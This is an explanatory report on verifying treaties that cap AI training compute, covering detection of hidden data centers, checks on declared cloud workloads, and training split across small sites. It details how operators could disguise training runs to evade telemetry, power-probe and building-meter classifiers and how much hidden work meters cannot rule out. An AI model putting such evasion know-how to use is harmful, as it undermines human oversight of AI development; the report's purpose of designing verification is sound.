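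In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of chips traced to specific buildings at 15 percent, but that figure dates from November 2025. At that time, 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. *AI data centers* reports that in September 2026 Epoch's database covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, at 86 sites. By 6 November the estimate was 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 78 percent.

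Tripling the share in a year is impressive, especially since the world's total was growing fast. The remaining 55 percent are mostly not hidden. Epoch AI's researchers prioritize the largest sites, mostly cover the United States, and generally leave out data centers that opened before 2024.

A verifier can still learn little from the coverage figure about the sites that matter most to it. The 96 data centers that Epoch AI listed in late November have a combined computing power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts, an average of about 157 megawatts each. That average is almost 16 times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail. The owners of many of these sites have also announced them.

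Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method in a country that publishes less. It uses satellite images, cooling equipment, chip data and company disclosures to estimate that the Horinger site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts of power capacity for computing. A secret site would have no company disclosures, but its cooling equipment would be similar unless the state hid it.

### Where detection breaks down

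Koopmanschap and Barten examined how a site's visible features change as the site gets smaller. The table combines their findings with how long a site of each size, running at the 40 percent utilization used in the earlier examples, would take to break the strictest and loosest proposed bans.

| Site in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Ordinary places that resemble it | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
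|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | Smelters, cryptocurrency mines and declared data centers | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Chemical plants, paper mills, large hospital and university campuses | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses | 1 month | 79 years |
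| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses | 9.5 months | 790 years |

The power figure for the largest site is a range because the estimates count different equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips gives 100 megawatts, while Teague and colleagues put 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts, including the rest of the servers and the network. Power use also depends on the type of chip. By Epoch's figures, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 0.85 kilowatts of power for computing per H100-equivalent, while Horinger, which uses Huawei's chips, has about 2.1. A secret site with the best chips would therefore be less conspicuous than one with Chinese chips and the same computing capacity.

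Undeclared data centers become harder to find as their size falls from 10,000 to 1,000 H100-equivalents. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so a 1-megawatt site normally uses air-cooled chillers, the long boxes also found on hotels. Central chillers serve only 3 percent of American commercial buildings, but those buildings contain 19 percent of the floor space, so a verifier would see chillers on many large buildings. Power records are not much more help at this size. Koopmanschap and Barten could only narrow the number of data centers above 1 megawatt to between 1,325 and 30,000 worldwide, and other businesses with a steady load add to the list of candidates.

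A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air conditioning on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Satellite images, aerial surveys and electricity bills would show nothing distinctive.

The limits of the detection methods matter much less if the agreement's threshold is high. Reaching 10^27 FLOP within a year takes 80,000 H100-equivalents, which would be hard to overlook. A ban at 10^25 FLOP is harder to enforce, because 10,000 chips could reach that total in 29 days. Satellites could still find a site that size, but the search would have to finish before the run does. If the ban were at 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 chips could reach it in a month, in a building that none of the physical methods reliably detects. At that threshold, registering every chip would do more good than searching for buildings.

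### What changes when a state hides the site

All of these results concern data centers whose owners were not trying to conceal them. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and power records as only partly effective at finding a deliberately hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and as ineffective at finding one of 10,000. They therefore cannot rule out a hidden site of either size.

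This judgement is uncertain for two reasons besides the lack of research on concealment. Their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents for detecting sites that nobody has hidden rests on Clymer's analysis alone. The true limit also depends on what intelligence agencies can detect by combining every method, and they do not publish this. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more effort might find smaller sites, so verifiers with secret capabilities could do better than the public evidence suggests.

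Combining methods does help if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that satellites have a 40 percent chance of exposing a hidden site, and that power records and supplier documents have a 30 percent chance each. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 71 percent

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also assumes the methods are independent. A single decision, such as putting the site underground, could weaken both the satellite and thermal evidence, making the combined chance of detection lower than calculated. Supplier documents and insiders are valuable partly because they don't depend on how the building looks.

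Hiding a data center adds to its already high cost. Epoch AI estimates that a large data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, with roughly two thirds spent on servers and networks. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would cost about $380 million and a 150-megawatt site $5.7 billion. The estimate is for very large data centers, so the 10-megawatt figure is especially rough. No one has published an estimate of how much hiding either site would add, but a government that could afford a secret enrichment plant could probably afford the 10-megawatt site.

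### Private power and underground sites

A site with its own power station would not appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively straightforward at any size, and they warn that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own electricity could make private power stations seem normal. American companies already build them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI installed gas turbines for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Epoch's researchers still identified the turbines.

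A data center that generates its own power avoids drawing on the grid but leaves other clues. A gas power station has turbines and exhaust stacks, which analysts can see from above. At 35 percent efficiency, a 10-megawatt station would also burn about 65,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day, which requires a pipeline or steady deliveries. The verifier can compare national fuel statistics with known power stations, although a 10-megawatt station's share would be tiny in a large country. The fuel supply for 100,000 H100-equivalents would be much harder to explain.

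Going underground hides the building and most of its equipment. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites a more likely way to evade an agreement than underwater ones, mainly because engineers can reach broken machines to repair them. The verifier has the best chance of finding a site during construction, when workers have to remove rock and build roads and tunnel entrances. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already have methods for detecting underground construction. Once the site is complete, seismic sensors could pick up vibration from its machinery if the verifier can place them nearby.

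A hidden data center must also get rid of its heat. If a 10-megawatt site removed all its heat with air that warmed by 15 degrees Celsius, it would need about 550 cubic metres of air per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under five seconds. An underground data center therefore needs large vents or a supply of cooling water, and the verifier can look for both. This makes a large AI site harder to hide in a mountain than a centrifuge plant like Fordow, which would have produced far less heat, though no one has tested how well a thermal satellite would detect the difference.

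Fordow also suggests that it can take years to learn a tunnel's purpose. American agencies needed several years to become confident about the plant, and some of the clearest evidence emerged only later. FDD (2019) examined a document from Iran's nuclear archive that ordered the Defense Ministry to enrich uranium from 3 percent to over 90 percent, which Iran would have done at Fordow. Epoch AI notes that companies now take less than two years to turn empty land into one of the largest working AI data centers. A verifier that needed as long as American agencies did at Fordow could still be gathering evidence when the training run ended. An agreement should therefore let inspectors visit an unexplained excavation on suspicion alone.

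### Data centers on the seabed

Underwater data centers already exist, though on a small scale. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander is the only commercial operator, according to Teague and colleagues. Its modules off Hainan hold about 400 servers each.

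Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. They found that power and cooling would cause little trouble, because existing submarine cables carry far more than the 150 to 200 megawatts required and seawater removes heat well.

Repairs are the main obstacle to training on the seabed. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If interruptions increased in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every 30 minutes. Many common faults require someone to unplug a connector or clean an optical fibre, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. Microsoft's low failure rate offers limited reassurance, because its capsule contained no graphics chips and didn't need the dense network that training requires. Teague and colleagues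 think a rich state could install enough spare equipment to cope, but at a high cost and with severe delays.

Finding a working underwater site would be difficult. Teague and colleagues conservatively estimate that a 150-megawatt cluster in a calm lake would warm the surface by about 0.7 degrees Celsius, or 2.4 degrees in summer. Thermal satellites might detect that, but in most open coastal water the heat would disperse until it was indistinguishable from natural variation. Underwater microphones could pick up the steady hum of the site's transformers from roughly 5 to 20 kilometres away. Ships, wind farms and oil platforms hum at the same frequency, so the verifier would probably need an underwater vehicle with sonar to confirm what was there. The sensors would usually have to be inside the suspected state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast. Teague and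 colleagues suggest that parties agree in advance to host microphones and regular sonar surveys, and refusal would be grounds for suspicion.

An undersea data center is easier to find while the state is building it. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that a large cluster would need. Commercial ships carry transponders that report their position, and satellite radar can find those that switch them off. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-size submarines, and a data center capsule requires similar pressure-vessel skills. This evidence would not expose the site if the state had laid the cables before the agreement began or had passed them off as ordinary commercial work, though repair ships might still reveal it later.

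Teague and colleagues conclude that states are much less likely to use the seabed than an underground site or a building disguised as ordinary industry. They think the disguised building is the easiest to build without attracting attention, although both kinds of land site may be easier to detect once running. A verifier with a limited budget would therefore do better to spend most of it on satellite and thermal images of industrial land, and to watch the cable ships as a cheap precaution.

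## Checking what a declared cloud data center is running

Throughout the 1980s Iraq let the IAEA inspect its main nuclear research center, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. About twice a year, inspectors checked the enriched uranium fuel for its research reactors, and the fuel was always there. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers learned that Iraqi scientists had spent years studying uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site. The scientists had also irradiated undeclared uranium in a reactor the IAEA was inspecting and separated a few grams of plutonium from it.

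Routine inspections missed this work because they covered only material Iraq had declared, at points agreed in advance. Tuwaitha also had a legitimate purpose, so its scientists, laboratories and equipment purchases were not evidence of a weapons program. Similarly, a data center could pass a check that every chip matches the registry while some of those chips train a forbidden model.

### Why a cloud makes good cover

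A large cloud company rents computers over the internet to thousands of customers and promises to keep their data and programs confidential, so it often does not know what they are computing. The same chips can run a bank's chatbot in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. A group of 10,000 chips would be conspicuous at a university, but it is a small share of the chips at a cloud company that owns half a million.

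How much the verifier can learn depends on who is cheating. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, consider two cases. If the cheat is a tenant, who rents chips and controls only the software on them, the cloud company can monitor the tenant and report to the verifier. The cheat may instead be the operator, who controls everything in the building, including the records. A state that can give orders to a cloud company is in the operator's position, as Iraq was at Tuwaitha.

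Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest operator could declare a job falsely, leave it out, or declare it truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule. They judge a verification system by its weakest check, because a cheat will choose the violation that the verifier is least likely to detect.

The table compares four ways to test a declaration of computing work.

| Check | What the operator has to provide | Secrets at risk |
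|---|---|---|
| Customer identity checks | Names, owners and payments of large customers | Customer lists and business plans |
| Accounting for chip-hours | A log of every job, and access for meters or network devices | How busy the site is, and who uses it when |
| Re-running declared work | Stored programs, data and models for any job the verifier picks | Models, training methods and customers' private data |
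| Workload classification | Readings from the chips, or a place to attach a power meter | The kind of work, and possibly details of a model's design |

### Who the customers are

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and governments have considered a similar duty for cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Under an agreement on AI training, a provider could report the owners, payments and chip-hours of every customer above a certain size.

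Payments may be the most useful of these. A run on 10,000 chips for 100 days takes 24 million chip-hours, which would cost $48 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. A newly founded trading company would struggle to explain a payment that large. A customer that claims to need 10,000 chips to serve users should also have many users, which outsiders can check.

These checks help most against a tenant who deceives the cloud company. They are much weaker if the state controls the company, because its records could list a real firm with a real product as the customer even if that firm paid nothing. In that case, the verifier needs evidence about the computing itself.

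### Accounting for every chip-hour

A verifier that knows how many chips a site has also knows how many chip-hours it can supply:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − confirmed jobs − confirmed idle time

A site with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 40 percent utilization, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the strictest draft treaty, takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or just under 10 percent of the month's total. The verifier would need to account for chip-hours more accurately than that, because a state could spread the run over several months. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take a thousand times as many chip-hours, so the verifier could detect it even with rough accounts.

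Idle time is the easiest part of a declaration to confirm. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an idle Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, at 63 to 96 watts, compared with a rated maximum of 400 watts. A hall of supposedly idle A100s drawing 300 watts each would contradict the declaration.

Confirming how long a job should take is harder. Suppose the operator reports that a job ran at 35 percent utilization for a whole month, but it actually ran at 40 percent. The job would have needed only 87.5 percent of the reported time, leaving 900,000 chip-hours free, enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared computation. To notice this, the verifier has to know how efficiently that particular job can run on that particular cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Honest operators also run jobs inefficiently,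 so a slow job is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove cheating.

Baker and colleagues suggest looking for three signs of undeclared work: jobs that run slower than they should, chips that use more power than the declared jobs need, and detailed physical measurements that do not fit the declared work. A verifier could also install network taps, which copy some of the data passing between chips, and compare that data with the declared jobs. Taps can be added to existing data centers, although the strongest versions would require new hardware next to the chips. Each government would also have to check that the other's tap was not a spying device.

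### Re-running a sample of the work

An operator could invent jobs to explain the missing chip-hours. The verifier can test for this by rerunning small pieces of the declared work and checking whether the results match the declared ones.

Suppose the operator used 10 percent of a month's chip-hours for a forbidden run and reported invented jobs in its place. By the formula for sampling chips, a verifier that randomly chose 29 pieces of the reported work would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one from an invented job. If the invented jobs made up 1 percent of the chip-hours, the verifier would need 299 pieces for the same chance. At one chip-hour per piece, that is about 0.004 percent of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours.

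The operator must not be able to write the records after learning which ones the verifier will check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a way to prevent this. Network taps record the data going in and out of the servers and compute a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. When the verifier picks a sample, the operator must produce data that matches the hashes, and a sealed computer inside the facility repeats the work.

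This procedure needs more from the operator than any other check. The operator has to keep records of every job until the verifier no longer needs them, allow the taps and let outsiders help guard the building. The draft's target is for the system to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Epoch AI's estimates put the servers and networks at a 10,000-chip site at roughly $250 million, so the system would have to cost less than $25 million, and ideally less than $2.5 million. Nobody has built the full system, so these are goals rather than estimates.

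Sampling works only if the verifier can recognise a false result. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might produce records that pass the test without running the declared computation, and they say researchers still need to develop further tests to detect such records. The same job can also give slightly different results on different machines, so the verifier has to allow some error, and an operator could try to keep false results within that margin.

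Re-running a declared job confirms that it could have produced its declared result, but cannot show that the chips did nothing else. A verifier therefore also has to check the chip-hour accounts, which show whether there was time for other work.

### Keeping the sample secret

The records needed for re-running include models, training programs and data, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose re-running the work on a "trusted cluster". The verifier supplies the chips and guards against tampering, while the operator controls the room and everything that leaves it. The only output could be a verdict, such as "pass" or "fail". Under the working draft, the data stays inside the monitored facility, and not even encrypted copies may leave.

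In a small trial of a related idea, the UK AI Security Institute worked with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on confidential safety tests, using chips that can run a test without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. The participants were cooperating, but a hostile state might get around the chips' protections.

Cloud data centers are also harder to inspect because much of the data belongs to customers. A hospital or a foreign bank that rents chips has not signed the agreement and may be legally unable to share its records. States would need to pass domestic laws that match the agreement, and cloud companies would have to write the inspections into their contracts. Exempting customers with confidential data would give a state an obvious place to hide a training run.

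The parties would also have to agree on how to respond when a sample does not match, since the cause could be a failed memory chip, a software error or cheating. The check won't deter cheating if the operator can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every error as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification and escalating to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns of the cluster and partial penalties.

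### Recognising training from outside

Re-running covers only the jobs in the sample, whereas workload classification could monitor every chip continuously. It relies on physical differences between training and inference, which is the work a finished model does when it answers users. Both pass text or other data through the model. Training then works backwards to calculate how each number in the model should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass, and updates those numbers. Training therefore uses about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, and the update has a recognisable effect on power draw.

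Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a program could recognise training from readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier on readings taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at identifying whether a run was training. Collecting the readings does not slow the chips down, whereas a more detailed method from earlier research made the work 13 to 54 times slower.

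The researchers then spent five rounds devising disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. For each of 20 families of disguise, they trained the classifier on all the others and tested it on the one left out. It detected an average of 95.2 percent of the disguised work, excluding disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. For those, detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent, and the classifier from the previous round had missed up to 94 percent. A verifier should therefore keep its classifier secret and retrain it regularly.

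The classifier did much better on training that used several chips at once, as training for large models does. It detected at least 99.6 percent of the disguised runs on groups of up to eight chips. A frontier run uses thousands of chips, and nobody has tested the method at that scale.

False alarms would also be a problem in a busy cloud. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the work that was not training. If a cloud ran 10,000 permitted inference jobs a day and the same rate applied, the classifier would flag 306 of them. Repeated readings should remove some of these errors, but a job that looks like training in one reading may look like it again in the next.

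The larger weakness is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings. Customers have no access to that software, so the method suits a cloud company monitoring them. A state operator could report false values unless the chips had tamper-resistant monitoring, which they currently lack.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a sensor that the operator could not reprogram. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. The chip ran 17 published language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), doing inference and three kinds of training. It also ran 25 non-AI tasks, including sitting idle. They collected 930 five-second recordings.

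Gargiulo and Kulp trained the classifier on some of the models and tested it on others. It sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Since 510 of the 930 recordings were training, labeling every recording as training would have been right 55 percent of the time. They therefore also report an F1 score, which combines the share of a category's recordings that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct. Averaged equally over the three categories, the score was 0.955, where 1 is perfect.

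Gargiulo and Kulp then ran four disguises ten times on each of the 17 models, for another 680 recordings. The classifier trained only on ordinary recordings detected one disguise every time and the hardest 30 to 74 percent of the time. After they added examples of the other disguises to its training, it detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time and the hardest 48 to 88 percent of the time. An extra rule raised that last figure to at least 98 percent, but they wrote it to catch that particular disguise, so a verifier should not expect the same success against a new one.

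The disguises reduced training speed by between 28 and 69 percent. A disguised run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long, or need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips. A longer run would give inspectors more time, and either option would increase the chip-hours the operator has to explain.

These measurements come from one chip in a laboratory. Every training recording contained at least one complete update of the model, but a verifier's five-second recording, started at a random time, might not. The probe also has to be very close to the chip, so checking a cloud with half a million chips would take either an enormous number of probes or random visits. Accuracy fell only slightly when Gargiulo and Kulp kept one reading in 256, which suggests that cheaper instruments might be good enough.

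A sensitive probe could expose an operator's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover model designs and the text that users typed. An operator will probably therefore accept a slow meter at the building's power supply more readily than a fast probe beside each chip.

### One meter for the whole building

No one has published a test of such a building-level meter on a working AI data center. The best evidence is a simulation of power draw in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Thousands of chips training one model compute together and then pause to exchange results roughly once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm that inference for many users lacks. The paper's detector looks for this rhythm and follows it if it speeds up or slows down.

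When the simulated operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. It also has to be between the chips and any equipment that smooths the building's power draw.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the detector still caught at least 95 percent of runs at 43 of them. The strongest disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows, but a training run lasts much longer than that. Over a day, which has 288 such windows, an honest site would trigger about three false detections, while a run with this disguise would trigger about 78 detections on average.

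The average conceals how much better the disguise worked on some runs than on others. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 disguised runs, each for 24 hours, and set the alarm so that only about one honest site in 1,000 would trigger it. The test caught 44 percent of the disguised runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Most of the 13 percent that escaped produced so few detections that the test would not have caught them however long it ran.

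The escape rate comes from simulation, but Kimpson and colleagues measured the extra compute the disguise requires by training a real model on an A100. The disguised run needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same quality as an undisguised run, or 81 percent more after they tuned the training settings. At 93 percent, a 100-day run on 10,000 chips would take 193 days, or need 19,300 chips to finish on schedule. The test model had only 30 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, so the extra compute for a large run could be quite different.

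The table compares the three detection studies.

| Study | Evidence | Ordinary work | Hardest disguise | Cost of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 measured runs on nine kinds of chip | 98.2 percent identified correctly | 43–87 percent detected | None given |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 measured recordings from one chip | 97 percent identified correctly | 48–88 percent detected, at least 98 percent with a special rule | Training 28–69 percent slower |
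| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building, with costs measured on one chip | At least 96 percent of training detected in five minutes | 87 percent caught within a day | 93 percent more compute |

The simulation's results depend on how closely its power model resembles a real building. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements, but they devised the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Work other than training can also produce regular power cycles. In their tests, classifiers labelled five simulated non-training loads as training at least 97 percent of the time. One was a non-AI program with a repeating cycle, and another was inference with requests arriving at regular intervals.

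Many cloud customers train small models legally. Detecting training with a power meter does not show whether the run is above the compute threshold, so the verifier also has to estimate the run's size.

### How much work a meter could miss

It is hard to estimate how much computing took place from total energy use, because the energy per operation varies. In the other Kimpson study, the most energy-intensive operations on an A100 used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, mostly because they used different number formats. Even when the researchers assumed that the verifier could confirm the format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule.

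A declared job of 10^24 operations could therefore legitimately use about 306 to 608 megawatt-hours at the chips. If it used only 306, the operator could use up to 302 more for hidden work, and the meter reading would still be consistent with the declaration. Hidden work is also limited by the chip time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, a power meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of a chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because they measure capacity in the declared number format, and the hidden work could use a faster one. For hidden work in the formats common in training, the worst case falls to 66 percent. They also showed that some work can be hidden in practice, by running honest and dishonest jobs that used the same total energy. The dishonest jobs hid work equal to as much as 41 percent of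 capacity, though in a format poorly suited to training a frontier model.

The verifier can narrow the gap with more information. The table applies the calculated limits to a site with 10,000 H100s, assuming that the A100 results also hold for H100s, which nobody has tested. The times are how long hidden work at each limit would take to reach the thresholds of the strictest and loosest proposed bans if every hidden operation contributed to training.

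| What the verifier knows | Hidden work it cannot rule out | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use and declared number format | 116 percent of capacity | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| Also the chips' clock speed and the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34 percent | 3.4 days | 9 years |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI work in the tests | 7.1 percent | 16 days | 45 years |
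| Also that the chips were in use throughout | 5.9 percent | 20 days | 54 years |

Even the best case would be too weak to enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP, since a site could pass that limit within three weeks, but it would be more than good enough for a ban at 10^27 FLOP. The lower rows also depend on conditions a verifier cannot yet guarantee. Kimpson and colleagues say nobody can currently confirm a chip's clock speed from outside, although an antenna beside the rack might eventually make this possible. Without the clock speed, re-running the work hardly improves on the first row, because a chip's energy use per operation varies with its clock speed.

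The experiment used one kind of chip and its built-in energy counter rather than an outside meter. A meter for the whole building would also pick up cooling and power losses, which would widen the gap. Power readings are therefore best used to choose which jobs to re-run. An unexplained rhythm in the readings or a high energy total would justify re-running a larger sample of jobs.

### Runs rented abroad

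A state could also keep prohibited training out of its own data centers and rent chips in another country. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, because their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips there. If each server held eight chips as fast as an H100, the servers could have reached 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days at 40 percent utilization. American export controls generally did not stop Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad, and there was no agreement on training that the work could have violated.

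A verifier that checked only data centers inside China would have found nothing, and the drives would not have caused unusual internet traffic. An agreement therefore has to cover the computing that a state's companies and agencies use, wherever the chips are. Each party could declare its large rentals of computing abroad, and the host countries could independently report the same contracts. The verifier would compare the two lists, much as customs investigators compare import and export figures.

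A training run that a cheating state rents in a cooperating country should be easier to detect than one it conducts at home. The state is a tenant, so the cloud company has the customer's payment records and can take readings that the tenant cannot alter. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates for work on several chips apply most directly to this case. The company also has a reason to look if the agreement holds it responsible for violations it should have noticed.

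Attribution can be harder, because the customer may be a private company acting without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations. If a cloud company reports its customer, suspicion falls mainly on the customer. If it stays silent about something it could hardly have missed, the verifier can treat the cloud company as a possible accomplice.

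None of this helps in a country that has not joined the agreement and refuses to share records. Baker and colleagues propose keeping large numbers of AI chips out of such countries through export controls and energy policy. With a chip registry, the verifier would know how many chips are already there, and therefore how large a training run the country could host.

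## Detecting one training run split across many small sites

By 1991 Iraq had spread its main uranium enrichment program over several sites. The program used large magnets to bend a beam of uranium atoms, which separated the lighter isotope from the heavier one. Iraq ran early equipment at Tuwaitha, converted uranium elsewhere, and put its production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. It was also building a duplicate of the Tarmiya plant at Ash Sharqat, according to Health.mil's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination*.

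Iraq said Tarmiya made transformers. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recounts that inspectors who visited in May 1991 noticed a huge electrical load that did not fit that use. After they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis removing buried discs, which turned out to be the magnets, from a spot near Tuwaitha. On the next mission, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment away. Iraq declared the program on 7 July.

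Tarmiya drew enough power to arouse suspicion, but a state could split a training run among sites that each draw less than 20 kilowatts. A verifier would then have to detect the run some other way.

### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually split a training run by giving each group of chips a full copy of the model and different training examples. At every step, each group calculates how much each parameter should change. The groups then average their results and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. Chips exchange updates multiple times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

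Each set of changes is about as large as the model itself. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long the exchange would take over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. The example is DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, with the data travelling out and back, one step takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

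The whole run needs about 235,000 steps, which would take some 5,000 years over the home connection. Data centers avoid this delay with links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second, thousands of times as much.

Slow links also delay the intermediate results that chips must continuously exchange when a model is too large to fit on one chip. Every copy of the model has to wait for the slowest one before the next step, so a single broken or badly connected machine can stall the run.

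### Training over ordinary connections

The copies do not have to stay identical at every step. In a family of methods called DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), each site trains its own copy for many steps, and the sites average their accumulated changes only occasionally. The first DiLoCo experiments left up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, according to Epoch AI, and so cut the traffic about 500-fold. Developers can also shrink each exchange by sending only the largest changes and rounding them.

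In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined the two techniques to train a model over ordinary internet links. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and about 17 participants contributed to each round on average. They trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The model scored 67.1 percent on a widely used test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a data center and released in 2023. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, but it was trained on nearly twice as much text.

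Companies have commercial reasons to improve these methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes how Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, partly to use idle chips. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for the conventional method. The system also kept training when an entire group of chips dropped out. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates how some developers may eventually link a dozen huge data centers to get around local power limits. A verifier could still see each of those data centers from space.

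### What a dispersed run would cost

The most detailed estimate for small sites comes from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026). Robi Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers wrote the strictest of the draft treaties. He built a simulator to test whether a well-funded developer could get around that treaty. In his scenario, each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which the treaty requires monitoring. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, and the run can last 740 days.

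| Size of run | Sites | Hardware cost | Share of computing that survives dispersal | Equivalent well-proportioned run at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 80 percent | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 37 percent | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 15 percent | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39 percent | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

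The first run is cheap because it is slow, using 32 chips across two sites. A state that wanted to finish in six months instead of two years would need about four times as much hardware, or eight sites. For 10^25 FLOP, it would need at least 136 sites and about $123 million, and somewhat more in practice because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows.

The two-year limit is an assumption about the agreement. Rahman calculates that at today's pace of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months is a mistake, because a developer who waited for better chips and software would overtake it. If a treaty slowed progress sharply, a cheat would lose much less by training for longer, though a longer run would also leave more time for detection.

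The costs cover chips, servers and networking, but not buildings, electricity or staff. Assuming 1 kilowatt per H100, the 34 sites would use about 9.7 million kilowatt-hours over the whole run. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add only about $1 million.

### Where the computing goes

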